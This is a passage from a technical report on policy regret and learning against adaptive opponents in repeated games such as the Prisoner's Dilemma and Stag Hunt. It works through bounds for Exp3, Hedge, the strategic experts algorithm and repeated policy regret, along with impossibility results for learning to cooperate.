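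If a million rounds are split into blocks of 100, the learner plays *J* = 10,000 blocks. The bound that Arora, Dekel and Tewari use for Exp3 with *k* actions is √(7*Jk* ln *k*), or about 312 for two actions. Multiplying by the block length gives about 31,150. Tit-for-tat has *m* = 1, so the second term adds 10,000, and no rounds are left over. Policy regret is therefore at most about 41,150, or 0.041 per round. Blocks of about 74 rounds would minimise the bound, but only to about 0.040 per round.

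When the learner plays in blocks, the counting proof from the ordinary game limits defection instead of cooperation. Each defecting block adds at least 0.392 to the learner's external regret over blocks, so on average Exp3 defects in at most about 795 of the 10,000 blocks and cooperates in at least 92% of rounds. Without blocks, Exp3's regret bound for a million rounds is about 3,115, so it can cooperate in at most 1.6% of them.

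In short games the guarantee is much weaker. Over 1,000 rounds, even the best block length gives a policy regret bound of about 0.40 per round, which a player who always defects also satisfies. Mini-batched Exp3 may well do better against tit-for-tat, but the general theorem does not prove it.

### The limit on how fast policy regret can shrink

With payoff-only feedback, no algorithm can guarantee policy regret much below *T*^(2/3) against every opponent with a short memory. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proves this using an opponent that reacts to the player only by subtracting 1 from the payoff whenever the player changes action, which requires remembering only the player's previous move.

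The problem is hard because the player can learn which action is better only by switching. Both actions' losses follow the same random path, except that one action's loss is always lower by about *T*^(−1/3), so a player who keeps to one action can't tell whether it is the better one. The difference is so small that the player needs about *T*^(2/3) switches to detect it, and those switches add about *T*^(2/3) to the player's loss. A player who switches less often can't identify the better action and loses about *T*^(−1/3) in each round, which also adds up to about *T*^(2/3) over *T* rounds.

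Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had already made this argument with an ordinary random walk, but such a walk drifts far outside the range from 0 to 1 that regret bounds usually assume. Dekel and colleagues replaced it with a walk in which each value is a small random step away from the value in an earlier round, often not the previous one. Changing the last 1 in a round's binary number to 0 gives the number of the earlier round, so round 180 builds on round 176. Each value is then the sum of at most about log₂ *T* steps, which keeps the losses in range with high probability. The player also learns little from a single switch, because few rounds after the switch build on a value from before it.

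The resulting lower bound for *k* actions is *k*^(1/3)*T*^(2/3)/(100 log₂ *T*). For two actions and a million rounds, this is only about 6, compared with the upper bound of 41,150 above. The theorem is therefore much more useful for understanding how regret grows than for estimating its size in a particular game.

For 13 years, a logarithmic gap remained between this lower bound and what mini-batching achieves. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) closed it for opponents that penalize switching, where the best possible rate is (*T*/log *T*)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Holding one action throughout each block, as mini-batching does, is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches up to four times at random within a block and gives the most weight to payoffs close to a switch, where the comparison between two actions is most informative. Ignoring constants,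 the improvement is a factor of about 5.6 with two actions and a million rounds.

Full feedback removes the difficulty only in part. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues compared the best rates for several kinds of opponent. Up to logarithmic factors, and with the lower bound of Dekel and colleagues included, they are:

| Opponent | Full feedback | Payoff-only feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √*T* | √*T* |
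| Oblivious, but charges for switching | √*T* | *T*^(2/3) |
| Reacts to the last two moves or more | *T*^(2/3) | *T*^(2/3) |

The last entry for full feedback relies on losses that can drift over time. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found it surprising, because mini-batching seems to work by limiting how often the player switches. With full feedback, a player can limit its switches and still have regret of order √*T*. But this isn't enough against an opponent that reacts in more complicated ways, because the player can't see those reactions in advance, even with full feedback.

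All these lower bounds are for the worst opponent of each kind, and tit-for-tat is far from the worst. Suppose a player defects for ten rounds, cooperates for ten, and then keeps to whichever action earned more. Against tit-for-tat, the defecting rounds earn 2.8 and the cooperative ones 5.4, so the player cooperates from then on. Policy regret is 12.0 − 8.2 = 3.8, however long the game lasts. However, another opponent could behave differently after round 20, and the player would never find out.

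### The strategic experts algorithm

The strategic experts algorithm, which De Farias and Megiddo designed in 2003, continues such trials indefinitely. It has a list of "experts", which are strategies such as always cooperating or always defecting, and follows one of them for a whole phase at a time. In phase *i* it picks an expert at random with probability 1/*i*, and otherwise follows the expert with the highest average payoff so far. The *n*th phase in which it follows a given expert lasts *n* rounds.

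After an expert's *n*th phase, the algorithm updates that expert's average *M* using the average payoff *r* from the phase:

*M ← M + (2/(n + 1)) · (r − M)*

By then the algorithm has followed the expert for 1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 rounds, and the latest phase makes up 2/(*n* + 1) of them. *M* is therefore the expert's average payoff over all the rounds in which the algorithm followed it. Unlike Hedge, the strategic experts algorithm uses only payoffs it received.

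The lengthening phases matter as much as the real payoffs. Suppose the algorithm plays tit-for-tat and begins with defection. The first round earns 1.0, and defection's average then falls towards 0.2 without reaching it. Cooperation's average starts at zero, so the algorithm tries cooperation only in its random phases. If defecting phases separate these trials, they go as follows:

- The first trial lasts one round and earns 0, because tit-for-tat is still responding to the defection before it.
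- The second earns 0 and then 0.6, which raises cooperation's average to 0.2, still just below defection's.
- The third earns 0, 0.6 and 0.6. The average rises to 0.3, and the algorithm normally switches to cooperation.

If every phase lasted one round, cooperation would earn 0 each time it followed a defection, so the payoffs would not lead the algorithm to switch to cooperation.

De Farias and Megiddo proved two theorems about the algorithm. Under the first, which holds against any opponent, the algorithm's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average that any expert achieved in the rounds when the algorithm followed it. On its own, this guarantee is modest, since an expert may have done badly because of what the algorithm did before following it. The second theorem requires the opponent to be "flexible", which means that an expert's average payoff approaches the same value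 whatever happened earlier. Against such an opponent, the algorithm does at least as well in the long run as if it had followed the best expert exclusively.

Tit-for-tat is flexible because earlier play changes only the first payoff after a switch, by 0.6 for a cooperator and 0.8 for a defector, and the effect on the average disappears over a long phase. The best expert is constant cooperation, so the algorithm's average payoff approaches 0.6.

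The mini-batching theorem is stronger in one way, because it covers opponents whose behaviour keeps changing, as long as their memory is short. But the policy regret bound compares the player only with fixed actions, while an expert can be any strategy, including tit-for-tat. The phases also lengthen on their own, so the player doesn't need to know how many rounds the game will last.

The main drawback is that the method is slow. In the example that begins with defection, the chance that phase *i* is a trial of cooperation is 1/(2*i*). If the algorithm otherwise keeps defecting, the expected number of trials reaches three only around phase 616. The defecting phases also get longer, so nearly 190,000 rounds have passed by then. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (De Farias and Megiddo, 2004) analyses variants that balance trials against exploitation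 differently, and proves that its general method also matches the best expert in the long run.

The 2003 theorems give no rate at which the average payoff improves. Poland and Hutter gave one in *Master Algorithms for Active Experts Problems based on Increasing Loss Values* (2005), for a different algorithm that also gives an expert control for increasingly long periods. Their bound on the shortfall per round is of order *T*^(−1/10), which, ignoring constants, falls to 0.01 only after 10²⁰ rounds. A few months later, in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (2005), they reported that the rate could be improved to almost *T*^(−1/3). The total shortfall over *T* rounds is then roughly *T*^(2/3), the same order as for mini-batching.

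## Proofs about two copies that both have low policy regret

Two copies can both have low policy regret and still defect in nearly every round. A copy of Hedge or Exp3 does not reward cooperation, so the learner has no reason to cooperate. Mutual cooperation also gives both players low policy regret if each reciprocates, as tit-for-tat does.

### How a Hedge copy reacts to cooperation

Suppose a learner holds one action for 10,000 rounds against a Hedge copy that uses the learning rate *η* = 0.0235 from the earlier example. As before, the copy's log-odds of defecting rise by 0.4*η* per round if the learner cooperates but by only 0.2*η* if it defects. The following figures, like the rest of this subsection, are derivations made here and not published results:

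| Learner's fixed action | Times the copy cooperates | Learner's earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | about 74 | about 44 |
| Defect | about 147 | about 2,118 |

When two Hedge copies play each other, each earns about 2,064. Policy regret is therefore about 54, or 0.005 per round, compared with an external regret of about 30. Both regrets grow like √*T* if the learning rate is set for the length of the game.

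Constant defection is the best strategy against a Hedge copy, even among strategies that react to history. Defecting earns more in the current round whatever the copy does, and it slows the copy's drift towards defection. The shortfall is therefore still only 54 when measured against the best strategy of any kind, rather than the best fixed action.

A similar argument covers any algorithm whose external regret is at most *R(T)* against every opponent. Consider what would happen if the learner held one action throughout:

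- If the learner always defected, the copy would cooperate at most 5*R(T)* times, by the counting proof. The learner would earn at most 0.2*T* + 4*R(T)*.
- If the learner always cooperated, each cooperation would cost the copy 0.4, so the copy would cooperate at most 2.5*R(T)* times. The learner would earn at most 1.5*R(T)*.

In the actual match, constant defection would have earned at least 0.2*T* against the copy's moves, so the learner earned at least 0.2*T* − *R(T)*. It follows that

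*P(T) ≤ 5R(T)*

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, then, two copies with guaranteed low external regret always have low policy regret too, and they have it while defecting.

The external regret guarantee must hold against every opponent, because the proof applies it to matches that were never played. Tit-for-tat has no such guarantee, since its external regret is 0.2 against a constant defector but would be 0.4*T* against a constant cooperator. The bound therefore does not apply, and the defector's policy regret can be linear in *T*.

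### The stability theorem

In 2018, Arora and colleagues proved a related theorem for all two-player games. It uses a modified policy regret in which each round's comparison replaces only the learner's last *m* moves with the fixed action. If the opponent's memory is no longer than *m* moves, this is the same as the original definition.

The theorem also requires both algorithms to be stable. To test an algorithm for stability, change the last *m* opposing moves it has seen, note how far its probabilities shift, and add up the shifts over all *T* rounds. The algorithm is stable if the total *S(T)* grows more slowly than *T*. If two stable algorithms with low external regret play each other, then each player's modified policy regret satisfies

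*Pₘ(T) ≤ ‖U‖ · S(T) + R(T)*

Here *S(T)* belongs to the opponent and *R(T)* is the player's own external regret. The factor ‖*U*‖, the spectral norm of the player's payoff table, limits how much a change in the opponent's probabilities can change the payoff. For our table, ‖*U*‖ is about 1.18.

The proof has two steps. The first replaces the learner's move with the fixed action but keeps the opponent's probabilities the same, which gains at most the external regret. The second lets the opponent react to the last *m* moves. A stable opponent's probabilities barely change, so the payoff barely changes.

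For Hedge in the Prisoner's Dilemma, changing one past move shifts the copy's log-odds by at most 0.2*η*. This shifts the copy's chance of cooperating by at most a quarter of that amount, and the learner's payoff by at most 0.8 times the shift in that chance. Over 10,000 rounds, these changes in payoff total at most 9.4*m*. Hedge's regret is at most 59, so its modified policy regret is at most about 153 for *m* = 10. More generally, Arora and colleagues show that Hedge and Exp3 are both stable and that two copies of either have policy regret of order *m*√*T*. The counting proof shows that these copies nearly always defect, so mutual defection is compatible with both low external regret and low policy regret.

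Stability is a strong assumption because a stable opponent hardly reacts to recent moves. Tit-for-tat is as unstable as possible because changing its opponent's last move always reverses its reply. Liu and colleagues object that the assumption limits the very adaptation by opponents that policy regret was meant to capture.

A reviewer of the paper by Arora and colleagues also objected that changing only the last *m* moves does not describe a player who uses one action throughout. This does not affect the conclusion for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the bound of 5*R(T)* above uses the original definition. It does matter in Stag Hunt, where two Hedge copies that start at even odds almost always settle on hare and earn about 5,015 each over 10,000 rounds. A player who had always hunted stag would have led the copy to hunt stag too and earned about 9,867. Policy regret under the original definition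 is therefore about 4,850, nearly 0.5 per round, while the modified version with *m* = 10 is at most about 377. The stability theorem would be false in Stag Hunt if it used the original definition.

### Two mini-batched copies

Two mini-batched copies of Exp3 don't cooperate with each other, even though mini-batching makes Exp3 cooperate with tit-for-tat. The following derivation, also made for this report, shows why.

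Suppose both copies use blocks of *τ* rounds and start them in the same round. Neither copy changes its action during a block, so every round of the block has the same payoffs. If one copy cooperates and the other defects, for example, the cooperator averages 0 over the block and the defector averages 1.0. The learning algorithm inside each copy is therefore playing an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with *T*/*τ* rounds, one per block. By the counting proof, it cooperates in at most *R*(*T*/*τ*)/0.2 blocks.

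In the earlier example of a million rounds in blocks of 100, Exp3's regret bound over 10,000 blocks is about 312. Each copy therefore cooperates in at most about 1,558 blocks on average, or 16%, compared with at least 92% against tit-for-tat.

Tit-for-tat responds from the second round of a block, so the learner sees the effect of its action in the other 99 rounds. A copy, however, fixes its action for the whole block, so it can respond only in later blocks. By then the learner has chosen again, and its algorithm attributes the copy's new behaviour to the new choice. Longer blocks do not help because the copy's blocks become longer too.

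Even a learner that correctly attributed the copy's later behaviour to its own earlier choices would find that cooperation had not benefited it, because cooperative blocks also push the copy towards defection faster.

None of this contradicts the mini-batching theorem, which requires blocks longer than the opponent's memory. No block is long enough here, because a copy's choice depends on every earlier block. The theorem's conclusion still holds, because applying the argument for 5*R(T)* to blocks gives a policy regret of at most 5*τR*(*T*/*τ*), which is of order *T*^(2/3) if *τ* is of order *T*^(1/3). In the example it is about 156,000, or 0.16 per round. Policy regret is low because constant cooperation would have earned little against this opponent.

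Later work has extended policy regret to Markov games, in which the players' moves also change a shared state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) and Arora both analyse one learner against an adaptive opponent, so neither establishes what happens when two learners play each other.

### Policy equilibrium

When players have low external regret, the empirical distribution of their moves approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Arora and colleagues looked for the corresponding set for policy regret. They used distributions over the players' ways of reacting, because policy regret depends on how players would have reacted to moves they never saw, and a distribution over moves alone doesn't include that information.

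If each player remembers one round, a way of reacting is a function from the other player's last move to the player's own next move. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four such functions: always cooperate, always defect, repeat the other's last move (tit-for-tat), and play the opposite of it. Let *π* be a distribution over pairs (*f*, *g*), with *f* for the row player and *g* for the column player. In each round, draw a pair from *π*. If the row player last played *a* and the column player last played *b*, they next play *f(b)* and *g(a)*.

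The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its four states are the possible pairs of moves. A stationary distribution gives each state a frequency that stays the same from one round to the next, and a chain may have more than one such distribution.

Suppose the row player switches to a fixed action *a*. The column player's function *g* still comes from *π*, but its input is now always *a*, so the row player earns the average of *u(a, g(a))*. The distribution *π* is a policy equilibrium if its chain has a stationary distribution in which neither player would earn more by switching to any fixed action.

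To check two tit-for-tat functions, follow the chain from each state. Mutual cooperation leads to itself, and so does mutual defection. If one player cooperated and the other defected, they swap roles in every round. A player who switched to constant cooperation would earn 0.6, and one who switched to constant defection would earn 0.2. The possible long-run patterns compare as follows:

| Long-run play of two tit-for-tat functions | Average payoff | Payoff from always cooperating | Passes the test? |
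|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| They take turns defecting | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.6 | No |

The definition requires only that one stationary distribution meet its condition, so the pair is a policy equilibrium and supports mutual cooperation. Two constant defectors are also a policy equilibrium, because each earns 0.2 and would earn nothing by switching to cooperation.

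When a constant defector plays against tit-for-tat, the long-run play is mutual defection, just as it is between two constant defectors. But this pair is not a policy equilibrium, because the defector would have earned 0.6 by always cooperating. The only difference from two constant defectors is that tit-for-tat would have responded to cooperation by cooperating.

Mutual defection is a policy equilibrium only if each player would answer constant cooperation with cooperation at most a third of the time, since 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, the payoff from mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is a policy equilibrium only if each player would answer constant defection with cooperation at most half the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.6, the payoff from mutual cooperation.

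Every coarse correlated equilibrium is the long-run play of some policy equilibrium. Arora and colleagues prove this by constructing stable algorithms that converge to it, but there is a shorter proof. Suppose the players draw a pair of moves from the coarse correlated equilibrium in each round, regardless of earlier moves. Each player's reaction is then a constant function of the other's moves, so switching to a fixed action doesn't change how the other player behaves. The condition for a policy equilibrium therefore reduces to the condition for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which the distribution satisfies by assumption.

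The converse is false, so coarse correlated equilibria are a strict subset. The example of Arora and colleagues has a column player who is indifferent between all outcomes and plays *c* after the row player's *a* and *d* after *b*. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Column plays *c* | Column plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 3/4 | 0 |
| **Row plays *b*** | 1 | 0 |

Playing *a* forever earns 3/4 per round. Switching to *b* would earn 1 if the column player kept playing *c*, but the column player would respond with *d*, and the switch would earn nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an example where both players have something at stake, mutual cooperation between two tit-for-tat functions is a policy equilibrium, while the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection.

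Arora and colleagues prove that if both players have low policy regret, their record of play, together with the records that would have followed each switch to a fixed action, approaches the set of policy equilibria. As with external regret, the theorem doesn't guarantee that play settles on a particular member of the set.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

The definition requires at least one stationary distribution to pass the test, but a reviewer of the paper by Arora and colleagues pointed out that play could settle on another that fails. For example, two tit-for-tat functions that start from mutual defection keep defecting forever. The reviewer suggested that mixing in a little random play would leave only one stationary distribution, with relatively little downside.

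In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tit-for-tat players lose a substantial amount when they sometimes move at random. Suppose each player chooses at random in 1% of rounds. These choices move the players between cooperating, defecting and taking turns defecting, and in the long run all four pairs of moves are equally common. Each player averages 0.45, but either player could average 0.597 by always cooperating instead, so two tit-for-tat players are no longer a policy equilibrium. Any nonzero rate of random choices, however small, gives the same average of 0.45.

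A more forgiving version is a policy equilibrium. Each player answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers defection with cooperation 40% of the time. With the same 1% of random choices, each averages 0.5975, whereas always cooperating would earn 0.5970 and always defecting 0.521. The pair cooperates in almost 99% of rounds.

But a player who alternates between the two actions can exploit the forgiving player. Leaving out mistakes, the alternating player earns 1.0 when it defects after a cooperation and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 when it cooperates after a defection. The average is 0.62, more than the 0.6 from always cooperating. Policy regret doesn't count this gain because its comparators never change action. Arora and colleagues ended their paper by asking, among other things, what would happen with more complicated comparators.

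### Repeated policy regret

Liu and colleagues addressed that question in 2026 with repeated policy regret. A strategy in their definition specifies the probability of each move after every possible history. Let *sₜ* be the learner's strategy in round *t*, let *oₜ* be the opponent's, and let *V* be the learner's total expected payoff. Repeated policy regret is then

*max over ŝ in 𝒞 of V(ŝ₁, …, ŝ_T; o₁, …, o_T) − V(s₁, …, s_T; o₁, …, o_T)*

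The set 𝒞 contains the permitted comparators, which may react to history, as the opponent's strategies do, and may change over time. If a comparator defects in round 5, the opponent's strategy for round 6 receives a history containing that defection, which can affect all later play.

The definition keeps the sequence *o₁, …, o_T* fixed. If the opponent is a copy that revises its strategy as it learns, the comparison includes how each strategy would have responded to a different history, but not how that history would have changed the copy's revisions. The regret therefore depends on how we describe the learner. If we describe Hedge as a single strategy that converts a history into probabilities, repeated policy regret for two Hedge copies is the 54 calculated above, since constant defection is the best strategy of any kind. If we describe Hedge as a series of probabilities that it revises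 after each round, the comparison holds those probabilities fixed, and repeated policy regret equals the external regret of about 30. Both numbers are low, and the copies defect in either case.

Two tit-for-tat players also have low repeated policy regret. As in the ten-round example, a comparator can gain 0.4 by defecting in the last round. Defecting earlier also gains 0.4, but tit-for-tat then defects in the next round. In that round, the comparator earns 0 instead of 0.6 if it cooperates, or 0.2 instead of 1.0 if it defects. Both losses exceed the 0.4 gain, so total regret is at most 0.4. Two players who always defect have no repeated policy regret, because no strategy earns more against a constant defector than always defecting.

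### When low repeated policy regret is possible

No learner can have low repeated policy regret against every comparator and every opponent. Liu and colleagues identify three necessary restrictions, and for each one they give a game in which regret is linear if that restriction is dropped.

The total change in the comparator's strategies must grow more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*. Consider a game in which the learner guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. In each round the opponent shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess, so the learner is wrong at least half the time on average. A comparator that can change freely is right every time, so the learner's regret is at least *T*/2.

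The comparator must also have an imperfect memory. With a perfect memory, a single fixed strategy can identify each round by the length of the history and prescribe a separate guess for it, so it wins the coin game just as easily.

There must also be a limit on how long the learner's moves can affect the opponent. In the third example, the opponent commits in round 1 either to copy the learner's first move forever or to do the opposite forever. The learner must move before it knows the rule, and the opponent can choose the rule that is more likely to lead to permanent defection. The right first move would have led to permanent cooperation, so regret is again linear. Limiting how many rounds the opponent remembers would not help, because the opponent can preserve the information by repeating its own last move.

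Liu and colleagues therefore require memory to fade exponentially rather than cut off sharply. If two histories agree in their last *L* rounds, the probability of any move after one history must be at least 1 − *γ*^(*L*+1) times its probability after the other, for some *γ* below 1. Setting *L* = 0 covers every pair of histories, so a move that is possible after one history must be possible after all of them. This excludes exact tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and never after the opponent defects. The tit-for-tat pair that motivates the new measure thus fails the conditions for the algorithms' guarantees, although a version with occasional random moves may satisfy them.

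### Three algorithms

Minimising repeated policy regret is computationally hard because the effect of a strategy in one round depends on the strategies in the rounds before and after. The optimisation problem is not convex, so a method that improves the strategy step by step can stop at one that is not the best. Liu and colleagues propose three ways to avoid this difficulty. The last column of the table leaves out constants, logarithms and the error from ignoring old rounds. *P* is the limit on how much the comparator changes, and *Δ* is the sum of the changes in the opponents' strategies.

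| Approach | How it chooses a strategy | What it needs | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation oracle | Takes the strategy that would have done best so far, after adding random noise, and starts afresh at intervals | A solver for the hard optimisation problem | (*P*/*T*)^(1/5) |
| Local regret | Moves the strategy a small step in the direction that would have raised the payoff | A weaker measure, in which the comparator departs from the learner's strategy in one round at a time | (*P*/*T*)^(1/2) |
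| Long-run frequencies | Chooses how often each recent history and pair of moves should occur, then derives a strategy from that | Opponents that change their strategies slowly | (*Δ*/*T*)^(1/4) |

The third approach treats the last *M* rounds as the state of a Markov game. The average payoff is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the problem becomes convex. But the learner does not control the opponent, so the frequencies it chooses may not match the opponent's play. After each round, the algorithm therefore adds a constraint that penalises the mismatch.

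All three algorithms use the opponent's strategy in their updates, including what the opponent would have done after histories that did not occur. A record of moves does not contain this, so the copies would have to show each other their strategies or infer them.

For the first two algorithms, the guarantees rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both proofs use an estimate that requires *γ* to be at most 1/(2(*N* + 2)) for *N* players, or 1/8 for two. The rest of this argument is our own derivation for our payoff table. When *γ* is 1/8, a player's chance of cooperating after one history can differ from its chance after any other by at most 1/15, for example 8/15 instead of 7/15. Older moves have a much smaller effect. A cooperative move immediately lowers a player's payoff by at least 0.2, and the changes it could cause in both players' later moves add up to a benefit of less than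 0.11. Defection is therefore better after every history, so two copies that satisfy these conditions and have low regret cooperate in only a vanishing share of rounds.

The long-run-frequency algorithm allows stronger reactions. It requires a memory of at most *M* rounds and a small minimum probability for each action. The forgiving players who choose at random 1% of the time meet both requirements, so the conditions do not rule out cooperation in this case.

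### Subgame perfect equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game, neither player can earn more by changing strategy at the start. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the same after every history, including those the players' strategies would never produce. Two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but not a subgame perfect one. After a single mistaken defection they take turns defecting and average 0.5, but a player who forgave the mistake would restore mutual cooperation and earn 0.6.

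Liu and colleagues prove that low repeated policy regret leads to approximate subgame perfect equilibria under the memory and minimum-probability requirements of their third algorithm. Suppose all players have low regret over *T₀* rounds and then repeat the same sequence of *T₀* strategies forever. After any history in this infinite game, no player can gain much by switching to another sequence of strategies that does not change too quickly.

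The result holds for every history because the random choices gradually erase the effect of earlier rounds. An unusual history can therefore affect the players' earnings only for a limited time, but the resulting error can still be large. If two players remember one round and take each action at least 5% of the time, the bound on this part of the error is 1,600/*T₀*, which falls to 0.01 only when *T₀* reaches 160,000.

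A similar theorem for local regret allows deviations that change arbitrarily quickly. But it requires low regret against equally fast-changing comparators, and Liu and colleagues have no algorithm that achieves this. They give a separate algorithm that computes an approximate subgame perfect coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' strategies may be correlated. The approximation error shrinks like *T₀*^(−2/7) if all players follow the algorithm.

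These results concern games without a last round. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is to defect in every round. Players defect in the last round because no one can punish them afterwards. Cooperating in the round before therefore cannot earn a reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Without a last round, there are many equilibria. One is to defect after every history, for an average payoff of 0.2. By the folk theorem for repeated games, players can also sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs in which each earns more than 0.2, by threatening to defect if anyone departs from the agreed pattern. For example, they can both cooperate, or they can take turns defecting and average 0.5 each. Low repeated policy regret does not determine which of these equilibria two copies will reach.

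Liu and colleagues leave this problem, known as equilibrium selection, to future work, although minimising local regret led to the better equilibrium more often in their Stag Hunt simulations. The starting strategies probably matter. If two copies of the local-regret algorithm start with a 50% chance of cooperating after every history, neither rewards the other's cooperation, so the first update makes both less likely to cooperate after every history.

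## Limits on learning against adaptive opponents, and algorithms designed for copies

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent. Some opponents never forgive an early mistake, and others forgive so slowly that the learner gives up first. Researchers have responded by specifying which opponents an algorithm should do well against and adding a rule for play against a copy. When the resulting algorithms cooperate with their copies, they do so because of that rule, not because they minimise regret.

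### Opponents that never forgive

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved the impossibility by constructing an opponent whose losses depend only on the learner's first action. The opponent knows the algorithm and picks an action that it plays first with probability *p* > 0. If the learner starts with that action, every action loses 1, the maximum, in every later round. Otherwise no action ever loses anything. The learner's expected loss is *p*(*T* − 1), while a player who always played a different action would have lost nothing, so policy regret grows in proportion to *T*. External regret is zero because all actions lose the same amount in each round.

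The earlier opponent that either copies the learner's first move forever or does the opposite forever is a similar trap. With our payoff table, the learner should always defect after the first round, which earns 1.0 per round if its first move was right and 0.2 if it was wrong.

| Opponent | Best fixed action | Shortfall if the learner opens with defection with probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards an opening defection | Defect, for 1.0 | 0.8(1 − *p*) |
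| Rewards an opening cooperation | Cooperate, for 0.6 | 0.8*p* − 0.4 |

The best compromise is *p* = 3/4, which still leaves a policy regret of about 0.2*T* against either opponent.

An opponent can also defeat a particular algorithm by simulating it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that calculates how likely Exp3 is to choose each action next and sets the action's loss equal to that probability. The actions Exp3 is more likely to choose therefore have higher losses, so its probabilities even out, and with two actions it keeps losing about 1/2 per round. A player who always chose the same action would have lost very little per round in the long run, because the simulated Exp3 would have moved away from that action. Unlike a copy, which would use Exp3's code to choose its own moves, this opponent uses the code to predict the learner's.

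Less contrived opponents cause the same difficulty. *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (Powers and Shoham, 2005) compares an unconditional cooperator with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects forever. The learner can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with grim trigger. With our payoffs, a learner that defects at some point with probability *d* falls short of the best achievable payoff by 0.4*d* per round against grim trigger and by 0.4(1 − *d*) against the unconditional cooperator. The larger shortfall is smallest at *d* = 1/2, where both are 0.2.

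The problem does not depend on any temptation to exploit the other player. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, use a game in which the learner only needs to match its partner:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

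One possible partner plays 1 as long as the learner does, but switches to the safe action forever if the learner plays 2. The other does the same with 1 and 2 exchanged. A learner that knew its partner would earn 2 per round. A learner that doesn't know can do no better than pick 1 or 2 at even odds and keep playing it, which is equally likely to earn 2 or 1 per round, for an average of 3/2. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such partners may seem unrealistic in a cooperative setting, but consider it reasonable that an agent might retreat to a safe action when its partner does something unexpected.

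### Opponents that forgive too slowly

Excluding unforgiving opponents is not enough. De Farias and Megiddo's strategic experts algorithm has a guarantee against "flexible" opponents, and Loftin and Oliehoek state that condition precisely. For each fixed strategy *e* that the learner might adopt, there must be a long-run average payoff *μₑ* such that, after any history, following *e* for *s* rounds gives an average payoff within

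*c · s^(−r)*

of *μₑ* in expectation. The constants *c* and *r* must be the same for every history, and *r* must exceed 1/4. If *c* is 1 and *r* is 1/2, for example, a trial of 10,000 rounds measures a strategy to within 0.01, whether it starts in round 10 or round 10 million.

Fictitious play, which plays the best response to the frequencies of the other player's past moves, fails this test. Suppose the learner in the matching game plays 1 for a million rounds and then switches to 2. A partner using fictitious play keeps playing 1 until 2 becomes the more frequent move, which takes another million rounds. The learner earns nothing during those rounds and 2 per round afterwards. A longer history requires a longer trial, so no single *c* and *r* can work.

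Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a weaker condition. An opponent is "open-ended" if each fixed strategy has the same long-run average payoff after every history, however long that average takes to emerge. Early mistakes therefore don't permanently lower the average payoff that a fixed strategy can earn. Every flexible opponent is open-ended, and so is fictitious play in any game where both players receive the same payoff.

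Their main theorem is that this is still too little. For any *N* of at least 3, there is a game with *N* actions per player, and payoffs between 0 and 1, in which every learning algorithm meets some open-ended partner against which its long-run average falls short of the best fixed action by at least

*½ · ((N − 2)/N − δ)²*

where *δ* can be as small as we like. Leaving out *δ*, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 1/2 as *N* grows.

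The proof uses a game that pays 1 if the players match and 0 otherwise. Some learners eventually settle permanently on one action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled, then matches only the action the learner was least likely to settle on. A learner that settled on any other action matches in 1 round out of *N* and never switches to the action that would have earned 1 every time.

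Other learners never stop switching. Their partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current action, plays at random for that long, and then begins to match. The learner nearly always switches before the matching starts. The strategic experts algorithm is one of these learners, and its lengthening phases don't help because the partner lengthens its delay too. Some algorithms can settle or keep switching depending on chance, and for these Loftin and Oliehoek use whichever partner harms the learner more.

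For *N* = 2 the bound is zero, so the theorem does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same idea gives a bound for our payoff table, although the derivation is our own. Let *p* be the probability that the learner, facing a constant defector, eventually cooperates forever. Against that opponent it falls short by at least 0.2*p* per round. A second opponent defects until the learner has cooperated many times in a row, and then cooperates until the learner defects. The required number is so high, and rises so quickly after each attempt, that the learner almost never reaches it unless it has begun to cooperate for good. Constant cooperation would earn 0.6 in the long run. But with probability close to 1 − *p* the learner faces only defection and earns at most 0.2, so it falls short by about 0.4(1 − *p*). The larger of the two shortfalls is smallest when *p* is 2/3, where it is about 0.13.

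Changing how the learner is measured does not remove the limit either. Powers and Shoham suggest comparing the learner only with what it could still achieve after an arbitrary series of opening moves, so that early mistakes would not count against it. Loftin and Oliehoek show that their own bound still holds under this measure, because an open-ended opponent's long-run payoffs are the same after any opening.

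The theorem assumes a partner that knows the learner's algorithm and can calculate its future behaviour. There may be no computer program that can make these predictions for algorithms that may or may not settle. It is an open question whether a computable learner could succeed against every computable open-ended partner.

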